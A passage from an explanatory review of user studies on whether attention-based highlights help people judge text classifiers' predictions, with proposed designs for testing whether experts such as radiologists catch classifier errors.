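| Positive or negative review | Seconds | 10.52 | 10.83 | 10.74 | 11.21 |
| | Accuracy | 96.1% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Horror or comedy | Seconds | 9.13 | 8.72 | 8.74 | 8.79 |
| | Accuracy | 80.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 79.9% |
| Action or drama | Seconds | 10.85 | 11.25 | 11.66 | 12.28 |
| | Accuracy | 85.9% | 84.9% | 80.0% | 83.0% |

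People were significantly faster with CLS-A than with random shading in the first and third tasks. Overall, CLS-A did about as well as LIME and SHAP with much less computation. These results are reasonable evidence that attention often highlights words that help people recognise a review's sentiment or a film's genre.

The result from Bhan and colleagues isn't evidence that highlights are better than none, because no participant saw plain text. Random shading may simply have slowed people down. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, a 2019 study of people screening research papers and product reviews, workers were no more accurate with good highlights than with plain text, and bad highlights could make them less accurate. Workers who saw only bad highlights seemed to learn to ignore them. Bhan and colleagues mixed their four methods from text to text, so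 their participants had little chance to learn this.

The larger problem is that the experiment used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so highlights that push people towards the classifier's label will always seem helpful. On texts that the classifier gets wrong, the same highlights would lead people to the wrong answer.

### Liking, trusting and deciding

These studies disagree in large part because they measured different things. The physician judged whether snippets looked like good reasons, and the medical experts judged whether highlights felt helpful. The legal editors worked faster and felt more trust. Branting and colleagues measured whether their 61 participants made better or faster decisions, which is a harder test to pass.

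Readers' liking for an explanation is especially weak evidence that it shows how a model reached its prediction. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 lay readers to compare two kinds of explanation for a detector of fake reviews. One highlighted words using relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network. The other was a short text by a language model, whose instructions drew on the clues that people in earlier interviews had used to spot fake reviews. The written explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness. But an explanation built around people's own reasoning could persuade them even when the detector had relied on different clues.

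Experts can also reject an explanation that is faithful. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied explanations for predictions about European Court of Human Rights cases. If a lawyer disagrees with such an explanation, the method may have chosen a passage the classifier did not rely on, or the classifier may have relied on a legally irrelevant passage.

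Trust is useful when it is higher for right predictions than for wrong ones. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, measured this with 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool. They calculated the percentage of a model's right predictions that people expected to be right, and the percentage of its wrong predictions that people expected to be wrong. Their measure of reliance increases with the sum of the two. Someone who always trusts the model scores 100% and 0%, which adds up to about the same as the 50% on each that someone would score by tossing a coin.

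In a study of bird recognition in photographs, five kinds of heat map did not significantly improve trust or reliance compared with no explanation, while explanations based on concepts or on changes to the input did. The "attention" in the study's title refers to maps of important image regions from methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM. The study didn't test a transformer's attention weights or any text, so despite its broad title, it provides little evidence about highlights in a radiology report. Its method of measuring trust would still work well for text.

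### Testing whether experts catch errors

For a domain classifier, the most useful test would give experts documents with the predicted labels, some of them wrong, and measure how often they correct the wrong ones with and without the display. Overall accuracy isn't enough. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 radiology reports as normal or abnormal and gets 900 right, and radiologists then accept or reverse each label:

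| Radiologists' decisions | Label only | Label and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, out of 900 | 855 | 882 |
| Wrong labels reversed, out of 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 915 | 922 |

In this invented example, the highlights improve overall accuracy by making radiologists more willing to agree with the classifier, even though they miss 20 more of its errors. Researchers who tested only texts that the classifier got right would have only the first row of data and would conclude that the highlights help.

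*HoT* (2025) tested how well people judge right and wrong answers from a language model that highlights supporting facts in its answers. Without highlights, people correctly judged 79% of the right answers and 72% of the wrong ones, taking about a minute per answer. Highlights made them faster, but the paper relates its results to findings that misleading citations cause people to trust wrong answers. These highlights came from the model's written output rather than its attention weights, but attention displays could have the same effect.

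A third group of experts should see highlights that don't depend on the classifier, such as words that resemble the label's description. If this group does as well as the group with attention highlights, the benefit comes from marking relevant words, and a simple word search could provide it.

A test of whether attention displays help experts catch a classifier's errors needs many errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 75% in the share of errors caught, each group would have to judge about 150 wrong labels, and more if a few experts each judge many reports. A classifier with 97% accuracy makes that many errors in about 5,000 reports. Researchers could add errors to a smaller set, but experts who often see the classifier fail may become more suspicious than they would be in daily work.

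Developers who want to find faults in the classifier itself could run a different test. They could train one classifier to rely on a known shortcut, such as the hospital's name in the header, train another without the shortcut, and ask experts to identify from the displays which classifier uses it. If a display highlights sensible medical terms for both classifiers, doctors might rate it highly, but it would fail this test because they couldn't use it to tell the two apart.
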